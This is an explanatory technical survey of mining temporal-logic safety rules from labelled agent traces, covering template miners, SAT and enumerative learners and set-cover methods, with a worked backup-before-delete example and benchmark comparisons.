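# Mining temporal safety specifications from agent traces: templates, set cover and learned automata

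## What is a temporal safety rule, and what does mining one from traces mean?

A temporal safety specification is a rule about what an agent must never do, given what it has done before, such as "Never delete a file that you have not backed up." Whether a deletion breaks this rule depends on the agent's earlier steps. People mostly write such rules by hand, which takes expertise and easily goes wrong. In specification mining, a program instead infers the rules from traces, which are records of what a system did, often labeled acceptable or unacceptable.

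The agent may be a robot controller that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or a language model that calls software tools. In either case, the final result may not show the order of events. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking how tool-using language models follow procedures, includes two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs had the same prompt and final answer but different steps in between, so a test that grades only the answer passes both.

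### Traces and atomic propositions

A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run. For a tool-using agent, *Soteria* (2026) defines it as a list of tool calls, each with its arguments and result. Raw records hold far more than a rule needs, so someone first has to choose a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single step, such as "this step deletes a file". A labelling function, which may be a few lines of code or a trained model, then marks which propositions hold at each step. The miner's input is the resulting finite sequence of sets of propositions, so the miner cannot use any information that the labelling function leaves out.

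Take an agent that works on one file and does one thing per step: it reads the file (r), backs it up (b) or deletes it (d). A supervisor has marked three runs as acceptable (positive traces) and two as unacceptable (negative traces):

- P1 = r b d
- P2 = b r d
- P3 = r r
- N1 = r d
- N2 = d b

The supervisor's rule is "no delete before a backup". The miner has to recover this rule from the five traces and their labels. Real data sets can have the same form. In *AutoSpec* (2026), each session of a language-model agent is a trace labeled safe or unsafe, and a learning program uses these labels to refine a set of safety rules.

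### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for order in time to "and", "or" and "not". LTL was first proposed for concurrent programs, and its standard form describes infinite traces. An agent's run is finite, so its rules can use LTLf, which keeps LTL's syntax but adapts its meaning to finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, describes LTLf in detail.

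A trace has steps numbered 1 to n. A formula is true or false at each step, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 1.

| Formula | True at step i when |
|---|---|
| `p` (atomic proposition) | p holds at step i |
| `X! φ` (strong next) | i < n, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| `X φ` (weak next) | i = n, or φ is true at step i + 1 |
| `φ U ψ` (until) | ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j |
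| `F φ` (eventually) | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| `G φ` (always) | φ is true at every step from i to n |

The two versions of "next" differ only at the last step. P3 has no step after its last one, so `X! r` is false there and `X r` is true. The formula `not X! φ` is equivalent to `X not φ`. "Eventually", written `F φ`, is short for `true U φ`, and "always", written `G φ`, is short for `not F not φ`.

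Most mistakes with "until" come from two details. `φ U ψ` requires ψ to hold at some point, so it is false on a trace where φ always holds and ψ never does. The formula is true if ψ holds at the first step, even if φ never holds.

Some familiar formulas also change meaning on finite traces, so formulas copied from a textbook on infinite traces need checking. Over infinite traces, `G F φ` means that φ recurs forever, and `F G φ` means that from some step on φ always holds. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both mean only that φ holds at the last step.

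### The backup rule

In LTLf, "no delete before a backup" is written `not((not b) U d)`. The inner part, `(not b) U d`, is true when a delete occurs and no earlier step is a backup. The outer `not` rules out that violation.

| Trace | First delete | Backup before it? | `(not b) U d` | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 = r b d | step 3 | yes, at step 2 | false | true |
| P2 = b r d | step 3 | yes, at step 1 | false | true |
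| P3 = r r | none | no delete to precede | false | true |
| N1 = r d | step 2 | no | true | false |
| N2 = d b | step 1 | no | true | false |

N2 uses the second detail of "until": the delete arrives at step 1, so the condition on earlier steps holds trivially.

A natural first attempt at the rule is `(not d) U b`, "no delete until a backup". This formula classifies the other four traces correctly but fails on P3, because it requires a backup to happen eventually. An agent that only reads would violate it. Without a trace like P3 in the sample, a miner would have no evidence against this stricter version.

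The formula is also more lenient than the English sentence suggests. One backup permits any number of later deletes, so r b d d passes. With two files, a backup of one would permit the deletion of the other unless the atomic propositions distinguish the files. *Soteria* handles a rule of the same form for a booking agent, which must look up a reservation before cancelling it. Its specification is in first-order logic and, unlike plain LTLf, has variables for the arguments of the calls, so it can require that both calls concern the same reservation.

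### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

The sequence r d is a bad prefix, meaning a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into an acceptable trace. Even if the agent makes a backup at step 3, the first delete still has no backup before it. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) defines a formula as safe exactly when every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this notion beside its counterpart. Let P be the set of acceptable executions.

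- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite prefix such that all continuations of that prefix are also outside P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A safety rule can restrict the order of actions, as the backup rule does, as well as forbid single actions. One of their examples is first-come-first-serve, where the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one still waits. Their examples of liveness include termination, because a program might still stop however long it has run.

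Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example, and this is the problem with `(not d) U b`. The supervisor wanted only the safety property, that no delete comes before a backup, but the formula also includes a liveness property, that a backup eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way into a safety part and a liveness part.

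Their definitions cover infinite executions and treat a program that halts as repeating its final state forever. "Liveness" fits finite traces less well, as De Giacomo and Vardi remark, because once a trace has ended, we can check whether the awaited event occurred. The distinction still matters while a run is in progress. After `r r` the agent has made no backup, but its next step might be one, so no prefix rules out `F b`. A component that watches the agent and blocks actions can therefore identify the exact step that would break the backup rule, but there is no such step for `F b`.

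One can often tell from the formula alone that a rule is a safety rule. The operator `R` ("release") is defined through "until", with `φ R ψ` meaning `not((not φ) U (not ψ))`, so the backup rule is `b R (not d)`. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, study formulas in which "not" appears only in front of atomic propositions. If the only temporal operators in such a formula are weak next and release ("always" is a special case of release), it expresses a safety property on finite traces, and every safety property that LTLf can express has a formula of this kind. Strong next must be excluded because the one-step trace `r` violates `X! r` but a second read repairs it, so `r` is not a bad prefix. A miner that should return only safety rules can leave "until", "eventually" and strong next out of its grammar.

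Another approach keeps the grammar but changes what it means to satisfy a formula. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines a trace as acceptable only if every nonempty prefix of it satisfies the formula. Under this definition, every safety property that LTL can express has an LTLf formula. The backup rule keeps its meaning, because if a trace obeys the rule, so do all its prefixes. But `F b` now requires the agent to start with a backup, because the prefix of length one must already contain one.

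### The learning problem, and why the formula has to be small

The standard version of the task is called passive learning because the learner works with a fixed sample and cannot ask for more runs. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as follows: given two disjoint finite sets of traces, P and N, find an LTLf formula of minimal size that every trace in P satisfies and no trace in N satisfies. Size is the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree, so `not((not b) U d)` has size five (two negations, one until, b and d). The problem is NP-complete even for restricted fragments of the logic, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

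Finding a formula that separates the positive traces from the negative ones is trivial if the formula doesn't have to be minimal. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) gives the construction. For each positive trace α and each negative trace β, a formula `φ(α,β)` describes what α does at the first step where the two differ. Joining these formulas with "and" over all negative traces gives a formula that separates α from all of them. Joining the results with "or" over all positive traces then gives a formula that separates the two sets.

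On the five backup traces this goes as follows. P1 differs from N1 at step 2, where P1 has a backup (`X! b`), and from N2 at step 1, where P1 has a read (`r`). P2 differs from both negative traces at step 1 (`b`). P3 differs from N1 at step 2 (`X! r`) and from N2 at step 1 (`r`). The result is

`(r and X! b) or b or (r and X! r)`

It classifies all five traces correctly and has learned nothing about deletion. In fact `d` does not occur in it. The trace r r d satisfies the formula although the agent deletes a file with no backup: a miss, meaning an unsafe action that the rule lets through. A run that consists of a single read violates it, which is a false block, a safe action that the rule forbids. The formula has memorised how the positive traces begin. More data would not cure this, since the same recipe works on any sample in which no trace carries both labels, and the formula just gets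 longer. (On finite traces one trace may be a prefix of another. The formula then has to test whether a next step exists, with `X! true` or its negation.)

The construction is useful only as a proof that a consistent formula always exists, which means that a search that tries formulas of size 1, then size 2 and so on must eventually stop.

Neider and Gavran want a small formula because a list of differences overfits the sample and because people understand short formulas more easily. These are sensible reasons, but they don't guarantee that the smallest formula is the rule someone had in mind. For example, `not(d or X! d)`, which means "no delete in the first two steps", also fits all five traces, since the positive runs delete at step 3 or never and the negative runs delete at step 1 or 2. It has five nodes, as many as the backup rule. By Neider and Gavran's measure, which counts a repeated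 subformula only once, it is smaller than the backup rule, with four nodes against five. Yet it would block the harmless run `b d` and allow `r r d`.

Adding those two traces to the sample, with the right labels, would eliminate this rival, but others might remain. Neider and Gavran note that several non-equivalent formulas can share the minimal size, and that their method does not rank them. The formula a miner returns therefore depends not only on the rule that the labels reflect, but also on the sample, the operators the miner may use and how it measures size.

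The main families of methods fill in formula templates, enumerate small formulas and combine them by set cover, or learn automata instead of formulas. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys the standard problem along with versions for samples that have wrong labels or no negative traces.

### From program traces to agent logs

Attempts to generate properties of programs automatically go back to the 1970s. The term "specification mining" comes from a 2002 paper by Ammons, Bodík and Larus, *Mining Specifications*. Verification tools could search a program for errors only if somebody had written down what counted as an error, and programmers were reluctant to do so. The paper's tool instead recorded how working programs called a software library and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine. For network connections, for example, it would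 recover the protocol of creating a socket, preparing it, accepting connections and closing it.

The traces were not labelled as correct or incorrect, so Ammons and colleagues assumed that a program that has passed some tests mostly uses the library correctly, and that common behaviour is therefore correct. Their own experiment cast doubt on this assumption. They recorded programs that use the X11 windowing system and looked for a rule about how a program claims ownership of the current text selection (the mechanism behind cut and paste). When they trained the miner on all the programs, it could not find the rule because several traces violated it.

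They then went through 16 programs one at a time. The miner inferred a rule from the traces accepted so far, and an expert inspected each new trace that failed it and either added the trace to the training set or rejected it. Five programs violated the rule. Two had bugs, and three harmlessly used the selection mechanism for a communication protocol of their own. The final specification closely matched the one in the X11 manual. The method worked, but with an expert in effect supplying labels. The harmless violations also show that even a correctly mined rule can have undocumented exceptions.

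Most later research continued to study conventional systems. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) reviews 110 papers on hardware and software from 2000 to 2024. Engineers compare the mined rules with the original requirements, check them for signs of design errors or malicious code, and use them as documentation. A mined rule in these settings typically goes to an engineer, who can discard it.

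A rule may act directly on a learned agent. Bathie and colleagues cite reinforcement learning work that uses LTLf formulas to guide or constrain a policy, the learned function that chooses the agent's next action. Much of the work on language-model agents is very recent. *AutoSpec*, *AgentLTL* and *Soteria* all date from the second half of 2026 or just before it, and *AutoSpec* is the one that learns its rules from labelled traces.

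Few studies of safe behaviour in language-model agents address where the specification comes from. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), found 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing such behaviour. Fifteen concern verification, ten concern enforcement and eight concern the source of the specification, with one study counted under both specification and enforcement. The remaining six are background works.

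None of the eight mines rules from traces. Five translate English into temporal logic, and two deal with planning languages. The last, Constitutional AI, trains a model on a list of principles written in ordinary prose. Dantas and colleagues describe automated mining from demonstrations or regulatory documents as "nascent".

The obvious alternative to mining rules is translating them from English, but the results in the review are poor. On one benchmark for a planning language, GPT-4o wrote formally valid problem descriptions 96.1% of the time but correct ones only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better, but however good the model is, a syntax checker cannot catch a description that is valid but wrong.

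The count of eight may be too high or too low. When three of the reviewers later rescreened a sample of papers, all three voted to exclude three of the eight, because those papers translate English into logic in general and involve no agent. The search could also easily have missed a paper on mining rules from agent logs, because it ended in May 2026, before *AutoSpec* appeared, and none of its eight search strings contained the words "specification mining" or "traces".

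## How do template miners find rules?

A template is a temporal formula with blanks, such as "x always precedes y". A template miner takes a template and a log of traces, fills the blanks with every combination of events, checks each resulting formula against the traces and returns the ones that hold. Older miners had a few patterns built in. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) introduced Texada, which accepts any linear temporal logic (LTL) formula as a template.

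Texada does not use negative traces. That would be a serious problem for most learners because, as Neider and Roy point out, the smallest formula that fits a set of positive traces is `true`. A template miner avoids this problem because the template fixes the form of the answer and the miner returns every candidate that holds, rather than only the smallest.

### One template, six candidates

Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, write "x always precedes y" as `(not y) W x`. The operator `W` ("weak until") is like "until", except that x may never happen. The formula holds if y stays absent until the first x, or if y never occurs. The positive traces of the backup example contain three events, read (r), back up (b) and delete (d), which give six ordered pairs (x, y).

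| Candidate | P1 = r b d | P2 = b r d | P3 = r r | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r precedes b | true | false | true | no |
| b precedes r | false | true | false | no |
| d precedes r | false | false | false | no |
| d precedes b | false | false | true | no |
| b precedes d | true | true | true | yes |
| r precedes d | true | true | true | yes |

"b precedes d" is the supervisor's rule. It differs from the earlier formula `not((not b) U d)` only if a single step can be both a backup and a delete. "r precedes d" is just a habit of the agent, which happened to read the file before each deletion without being asked to. Enforcing this second rule would block the harmless run `b d`.

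Adding `b d` to the log as another positive trace removes the habit, "r precedes d", and leaves the real rule. The negative trace N1 = r d would also rule out the habit, because N1 satisfies it and a correct rule must reject N1. But Texada cannot use negative traces.

The surviving rule is easier to read when written with a past-time operator. In *General past-time linear temporal logic specification mining*, Shi, Xiong and Huang (2021) mine formulas such as `G(d -> O b)`, where `O b` ("once b") means that b holds now or held at some earlier step. Without past operators, the equivalent formula is `not((not b) U (d and not b))`, which is longer and harder to check.

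### How Texada checks the candidates

Texada splits the log into traces and extracts the events, using regular expressions that the user can supply. It parses the template into a tree whose leaves are the blanks. Then it tries the possible assignments of events to blanks and drops an assignment at the first trace that violates the resulting rule. By default, it never puts the same event in two blanks.

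A template miner can check a candidate with a linear checker or a map checker. The linear checker walks through the formula tree and applies each operator's definition to the trace, often reading the trace several times. The map checker first turns each trace into a table that lists the positions of every event. Most temporal operators depend only on which event comes first, so the checker can look up a few positions and skip the rest.

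Lemieux and colleagues illustrate the map checker with the rule "a guest login is always followed by an authorisation", on a trace with a login attempt, a guest login, a failed authentication and an authorisation. A guest login with no authorisation after it would violate the rule. The last authorisation is at position 4, so a violating guest login would be at position 4 or later. The only guest login in the table is at position 2, so the rule holds.

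The main computational burden is the number of candidates, which is about N^M for N distinct events and M blanks. This is manageable for two blanks. Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on twenty traces of 10,000 events each, with 980 distinct events and therefore 959,420 ordered pairs per template. Texada took 59 seconds, while Synoptic, a miner specialised in the templates they used, took 69. With four blanks, even 100 distinct events would give about 94 million candidates.

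A miner with fixed templates can avoid checking the pairs of events one by one. Yang and Evans describe one such miner, Perracotta, in *Automatic Inference and Effective Application of Temporal Specifications*. Perracotta keeps a table with one cell for each ordered pair of events, and each cell records how far its pair has progressed through the pattern. When an event arrives, only the cells in its row and column can change. For N distinct events and a trace of length L, the running time is therefore proportional to N times L, rather than the N² times L needed to check every pair separately.

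Lemieux and colleagues measured the difference. When the number of distinct events rose from 120 to 260, Texada's time rose from 2.42 to 10.21 seconds, roughly in proportion to the number of event pairs, while Perracotta's rose from 0.85 to 1.42 seconds. Texada is slower because it accepts any template.

### Where the templates come from

Many templates come from a catalogue that Dwyer and colleagues compiled in the late 1990s, after surveying hundreds of specifications that people had checked with verification tools. Its Response pattern, for example, requires every cause P to be followed by an effect S. Texada comes with 67 templates taken from this catalogue and from the tools Perracotta and Synoptic.

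Yang and Evans found that the Response pattern gives little information about two events, because it does not limit how often either occurs and allows S to come before any P. They therefore derived seven stricter versions. The regular expressions below ignore all other events, and a star means "zero or more times".

| Template | Regular expression | What it adds to Response |
|---|---|---|
| Response | `S*(PP*SS*)*` | nothing |
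| CauseFirst | `(PP*SS*)*` | the first P comes before the first S |
| OneCause | `S*(PSS*)*` | an S separates any two Ps |
| OneEffect | `S*(PP*S)*` | after the first P, a P separates any two Ss |
| MultiEffect | `(PSS*)*` | CauseFirst and OneCause |
| MultiCause | `(PP*S)*` | CauseFirst and OneEffect |
| EffectFirst | `S*(PS)*` | OneCause and OneEffect |
| Alternating | `(PS)*` | all three |

Perracotta can report the strictest template that a pair satisfies. On the three backup traces, its result differs from Texada's. With b as P and d as S, P1 and P2 both reduce to PS and P3 to the empty sequence, so the pair satisfies Alternating. The pair "r, d" fails even Response, because P3 has reads and no delete. Perracotta's templates eliminate the reading habit, but they also make the backup rule much stricter. Every delete needs a new backup, and every backup must lead to a delete, so an agent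 that makes a backup and then stops would violate the rule.

The same problem would arise with other traces, because all eight templates require that an effect eventually follows each cause. Each therefore contains a liveness property, and none can express the plain backup rule. The templates suit locks, which a program should release after acquiring them. For an agent's safety rules, "always precedes" is usually the better template.

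Templates over event names also have trouble when several objects are involved. Suppose a program acquires lock 1, acquires lock 2, releases lock 2 and releases lock 1. If the miner ignores which lock each event concerns, acquiring and releasing do not alternate, so it finds no rule. If it treats acquiring lock 1 and acquiring lock 2 as different events, and likewise for releasing, it finds six alternating pairs, of which only two are useful. Yang and Evans instead cut the trace into one subtrace per lock, which lets the miner find the general rule that acquiring a lock alternates with releasing it. The same method would help with an agent that handles many files, but it hides any rule that connects two objects.

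### Rules that hold almost always, and rules that hold vacuously

A single faulty run is enough to eliminate a good rule, so miners often accept rules that hold most of the time. Texada uses three numbers to measure how often a rule holds. The *support potential* is the number of steps at which the rule could have failed, the *support* is the number of those steps at which it didn't, and the *confidence* is the support divided by the support potential. If a log has three guest logins and an authorisation follows two of them, "a guest login is always followed by an authorisation" has support 2, support potential 3 and confidence 0.67. By default, Texada returns only rules with confidence 1. These numbers match intuition best for rules of the form "x is always followed by y", and are approximations for other templates.

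Lemieux and colleagues first tried counting the steps at which a formula is true. This count is misleading when a rule is vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because its trigger never occurs. For example, "every p is followed by q" is true at every step of a trace that contains no p, so the trace would seem to support the rule strongly. Counting only the steps that could have falsified the rule fixes this.

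This fix still admits rules that nothing in the log could have falsified, because Texada sets their confidence to 1, which passes the default threshold. A separate option excludes such rules by requiring a support of at least 1. On the backup traces, "after a second backup, the agent never deletes" is vacuous because no trace has a second backup. Even "b precedes d" holds vacuously on P3, so only two traces provide evidence for it.

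Perracotta instead cuts the sequence of Ps and Ss into pieces, each with some Ps followed by some Ss, and computes the share of pieces that fit the template. If a program acquires and releases a lock nine times, then acquires it again without releasing it, nine of the ten pieces fit, so Alternating scores 0.90.

Neither measure shows whether the exceptions are mistakes. If a rule holds in nine cases out of ten, the tenth may be a bug, or it may be an acceptable action that the rule would wrongly block. Yang and Evans found an example of the second case in JBoss, a Java application server. With a threshold of 0.9, which they describe as arbitrary, Perracotta inferred that enlisting a resource in a transaction alternates with committing resources. The server may release the resource instead, but committing was more common.

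### How many of the mined rules matter?

Template mining works well for someone who already knows what to look for. Lemieux and Beschastnikh tested it on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which five philosophers share five chopsticks, so no two neighbours can eat at once. They gave the template miner Texada the template `G(x -> not y)` and five one-minute traces. In under 0.05 seconds, it confirmed the rule for every pair of neighbours. It also returned the true but useless rule that a philosopher who is eating is not thinking.

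Their second log, from a program that uses a stack, contains a real counterpart of "r precedes d". Texada found that in all 87 traces, which contain 8,211 events, the program removed an item from the stack before it first added one. Removing an item from an empty stack is not a sensible requirement for a program, but more runs of the same program would probably not have eliminated the rule. Lemieux and Beschastnikh say that Texada was useful in both cases because they had a precise idea of the correct rules, and that it may generally be hard to tell correct rules from incorrect ones.

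Yang and Evans ran Perracotta on 17 traces of the Windows kernel, with about 5.8 million events in total and a threshold of 0.90. It returned 7,611 rules. They inspected 200 of these at random and judged two interesting, meaning that breaking the rule would have bad consequences.

Two filters made the output usable. One dropped pairs in which one function calls the other, since such functions always occur together. The other kept pairs with similar names, such as a function that acquires a lock and one that releases it. The filters left 142 rules, of which 56 (about 40%) were interesting. Many of the 56 were undocumented. When Yang and Evans gave ten of the inferred rules to a verification tool, it found a serious deadlock bug in the Windows file system.

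That is a good result for debugging, but how well the filters work depends heavily on the setting. The name filter keeps pairs of names that share more than half their words. Two tools called `backup_file` and `delete_file` would score exactly 0.5, so the filter would discard the backup rule. Yang and Evans found the name filter of little use on JBoss.

They also checked how many known rules Perracotta had missed, which few studies do. An existing Microsoft tool for checking device drivers had 16 rules about the order of calls, and Perracotta found four of them. It missed seven because the relevant events never occurred in the traces, so more data could have recovered them. It missed the other five because no template could express them. One of these rules is that a program may initialise a certain timer only once, which involves a single event, while Perracotta's templates relate two or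 three.

### Sketches and constraints on the formula's shape

One remedy is to leave more of the formula open. *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (Lutz, Neider and Roy, 2022) lets the user write a sketch, in which a placeholder can stand for a missing operator or an entire subformula. Unlike a template over a fixed set of events, a sketch can have infinitely many completions, so the user also provides positive and negative traces. The algorithm then looks for a completion that is true on the positive traces and false on the negative ones. It uses a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a propositional formula.

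A sketch may have no solution, even though some unrestricted formula always separates the traces. In the backup example, suppose the user writes `G ?`, meaning that something always holds. If a formula `G φ` with only future operators is true on a trace, it is also true on every suffix of that trace. N1 = r d is a suffix of P2 = b r d, so no completion with only future operators can accept P2 and reject N1. The backup rule fits this sketch only if `φ` can refer to the past, as in `G(d -> O b)`. Lutz and colleagues show that deciding whether a completion exists is in NP, meaning that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, though finding one may be slow.

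Vacuous truth causes trouble here too, including in the introductory example that Lutz and colleagues give. The sketch is `G(p -> ?)`, and in the negative trace q repeats forever and p never occurs. Every completion is vacuously true on that trace, so none can reject it, including their solution, `X F q`.

A sketch marks where part of a formula is missing but doesn't restrict what can fill the gap. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, a learner that accepts logical conditions on the formula's syntax tree and goals to maximise or minimise. For example, a user can require that the formula mentions a certain proposition, or that no temporal operator appears below the outermost "always". In the previous section, one formula separated the backup traces without mentioning deletion (`d`). Requiring a mention of `d` would have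 excluded that formula.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is an algorithm in which two processes must not enter a critical section together. Given a normal trace, an unconstrained learner may return "process 0 starts at its first instruction". With the sketch `G ?`, a learner may return "process 0 returns to its first instruction again and again", which is not the safety rule the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues had ATLAS search for an "always" formula with no temporal operators inside it and as many mentions of the two critical sections as possible. It returned "the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time".

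They then compared ATLAS with Flie, the SAT-based learner by Neider and Gavran, and with LTL-Sketcher, by Lutz and colleagues. The numbers below are how many problems each tool solved within three minutes.

| Task | Problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTL-Sketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the two-process algorithm | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules for a voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing a robot arm's specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
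| Weakening an overly strict rule | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

The comparison favours ATLAS, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around constraints that the other tools cannot express. Flie had to list formulas until it reached an acceptable one, and LTL-Sketcher had one attempt with the closest available sketch. The results still show that traces alone rarely lead a learner to the intended rule. On 485 problems without constraints, the gap was much smaller; ATLAS averaged 67 seconds and Flie 97.

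The last task in the table matters for safety rules that block too much. For example, one rule requires a radiation therapy machine to have a protective spreader in place whenever it is in X-ray mode, which also forbids harmless moments while the machine switches modes. From labelled traces, ATLAS can learn a weaker rule that requires the spreader only when the machine fires the beam in X-ray mode.

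This flexibility makes the method harder to scale. Texada can handle traces with thousands of events, while the traces in these experiments had at most 100 steps. The user also has to know enough about the rule and about logic to write the constraints.

### Separating assumptions from guarantees

An agent cannot control everything in its traces. A user may or may not send a request, for instance, and a rule should not hold the agent responsible for that. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of Rank 1, is a form of LTL that makes this separation:

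`(init_e and G safe_e and G F J1 and ...) -> (init_s and G safe_s and G F K1 and ...)`

The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the system guarantees if they hold. Each side has a condition on the first step, a safety condition for every step, and conditions that must hold again and again. The temporal operators are fixed, so a miner only has to find the propositional content of each slot.

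*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1Mine, a miner that exploits the fixed form of GR(1) specifications. It first tries a single proposition or its negation in each slot, then combinations of two, and so on, varying the number of slots at each size. A SAT solver checks each option and reuses what it learned from earlier failures. An option fits if every positive trace either breaks an assumption or meets all guarantees, and every negative trace meets all assumptions but breaks a guarantee.

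On 60 benchmarks that have GR(1) form, GR1Mine found a formula for all 60 within three minutes each. ATLAS found 33 without constraints and 22 with a GR(1) constraint. On 60 benchmarks from a competition whose specifications do not have this form, the numbers were 38, 18 and 1. (The GR(1) constraint for ATLAS covered only the "again and again" conditions, so the last comparison is not quite like for like.)

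All 98 formulas that GR1Mine found were realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy them whatever the environment does. Of the 51 that unconstrained ATLAS found, 12 were unrealizable. One of these required a particular sender to eventually make a request, which a controller can't force.

These results are weaker evidence of whether GR1Mine recovers the right rule. Each benchmark had only 20 positive and 20 negative traces of six steps, and Kouteili and colleagues counted it as solved when the miner found a formula that separates them, which many different formulas could do. The 22 failures on the competition benchmarks were exactly the cases whose true specification contains patterns that GR(1) cannot express.

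The backup rule also can't be expressed in GR(1) if the only propositions are r, b and d. The run `r b r d r d` obeys the rule and `r d r b r d` breaks it, but both start with a read, end with a delete and contain the same pairs of neighbouring steps. GR(1) conditions depend only on these features on a finite trace, where "again and again" refers only to the last step. Expressing the rule would require an extra proposition such as "the agent has already made a backup", which would make it a simple safety condition.

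## How does set cover build a rule that separates safe traces from unsafe ones?

A template or a sketch helps only someone who already knows roughly what the rule looks like. Otherwise, a learner can search the whole logic for a formula that separates the positive traces from the negative ones. Searching in order of size finds the smallest such formula, but stalls at around eight nodes. Set cover then takes the small formulas already tried, each of which classifies some traces correctly, and joins them with "and" and "or" into larger ones until the result classifies every trace correctly.

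### Exact search and where it stalls

Flie, the learner by Neider and Gavran, uses a SAT solver to search for a formula. For each size k, starting at 1, the solver checks whether any formula with k nodes separates the safe traces in the sample from the unsafe ones. Some variables encode the operator or proposition at each node and how the nodes connect. Others record whether each node's subformula is true at each step of each trace, and constraints tie these values to the meaning of the operators. Because Flie tries sizes in increasing order, the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

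The solver's problem grows with the number of nodes in the formula and the total length of the traces, and the solver must rule out every smaller formula before it tries size k. In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave Flie 256 samples, each with 50 to 2,000 traces of 8 to 15 steps. With a limit of 15 minutes per sample, Flie timed out on 85 of them and returned nothing for those. The formulas were simple, with no more than seven nodes in any answer on the 170 samples that Flie and both of its competitors finished.

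Enumeration uses no solver. It lists formulas in order of size, building each one from smaller ones, and tests them against the traces. The list soon gets too long. In *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) estimate that the number of formulas grows about sevenfold with each extra node, even with only two propositions and no "until". By their estimate, there are roughly 300,000 times as many formulas with 15 nodes as with eight.

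### Bit vectors and observational equivalence

Two techniques make enumeration much faster. Bathie and colleagues describe both as parts of a 2024 algorithm by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, which runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

A program can store the truth values of a formula on a trace as a row of bits, one per step. On P2 = b r d, the proposition `r` is 010 and `d` is 001. To compute `r U d`, the program shifts `d` one place to the left, which gives 010 and marks the steps just before a delete. It takes the bitwise "and" of this with `r`, which gives 010, then the bitwise "or" of that with `d`, which gives 011. On longer traces it repeats this with shifts of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so six rounds are enough for 64 steps. The first bit of the result shows whether the trace satisfies the formula. Here it is 0, so P2 does not satisfy `r U d`.

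The other technique, observational equivalence, reduces the number of formulas. If two formulas have the same bits on every trace in the sample, the program keeps only the one it found first.

| Formula | P1 = r b d | P2 = b r d | P3 = r r | N1 = r d | N2 = d b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `r U d` | 001 | 011 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| `(not b) U d` | 001 | 011 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| `not(r U d)` | 110 | 100 | 11 | 00 | 01 |

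The last row has a first bit of 1 on every positive trace and 0 on every negative trace, so `not(r U d)` separates the sample. This formula has four nodes, and no smaller formula works with the LTLf operators defined at the start. It forbids a delete that has nothing but reads before it. If every step consists of exactly one event, r, b or d, this is the supervisor's rule, because the only other thing an agent can do before its first delete is make a backup.

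Now suppose the agent gets a new tool that lists the files in a folder. The run "list, delete" has no backup, but it satisfies `not(r U d)` because a step other than a read comes before the delete. The rule was correct for the old set of tools, but it accepts this unsafe run. The learner could not have detected this problem from the five traces. It had discarded `(not b) U d`, whose negation is the intended rule, as a duplicate of the shorter `r U d`. Discarding duplicates cannot prevent the learner from finding a rule that fits the sample, but two formulas that agree on the sample can disagree once the vocabulary grows. Adding "list, delete" to the negative traces would distinguish these two formulas.

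Bathie and colleagues report that even with both techniques, enumeration cannot go much further than size 8. Besides the number of formulas, memory is a problem because the program has to store the bits of every formula it keeps. With more or longer traces, each formula takes up more space and fewer formulas are duplicates.

### Boolean Set Cover

At this point a learner has many formulas, but none that separates the positive traces from the negative ones. Boolean Set Cover treats each formula as the set of traces it accepts. Joining two formulas with "or" gives the union of their sets, and joining them with "and" gives the intersection. The goal is to combine these sets by union and intersection to get exactly the set of positive traces. Each set's weight is the number of nodes in its formula, and each union or intersection adds one to the total. The best solution has the lowest total weight.

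The backup traces have a solution with two pieces:

- `(not d) U b`, "no delete until a backup", accepts P1 and P2.
- `G not d`, "never delete", accepts P3.

Neither piece accepts N1 or N2, so `((not d) U b) or (G not d)` separates the sample. It has eight nodes (four and three for the pieces, and one for "or"). Each piece alone is too strict, but together they require the agent either to make a backup before any delete or never to delete. This is the weak-until definition of "b precedes d", the rule that the template miner found, but here nobody supplied the template. The formula is twice as long as `not(r U d)`, but it is a better rule and also rejects "list, delete".

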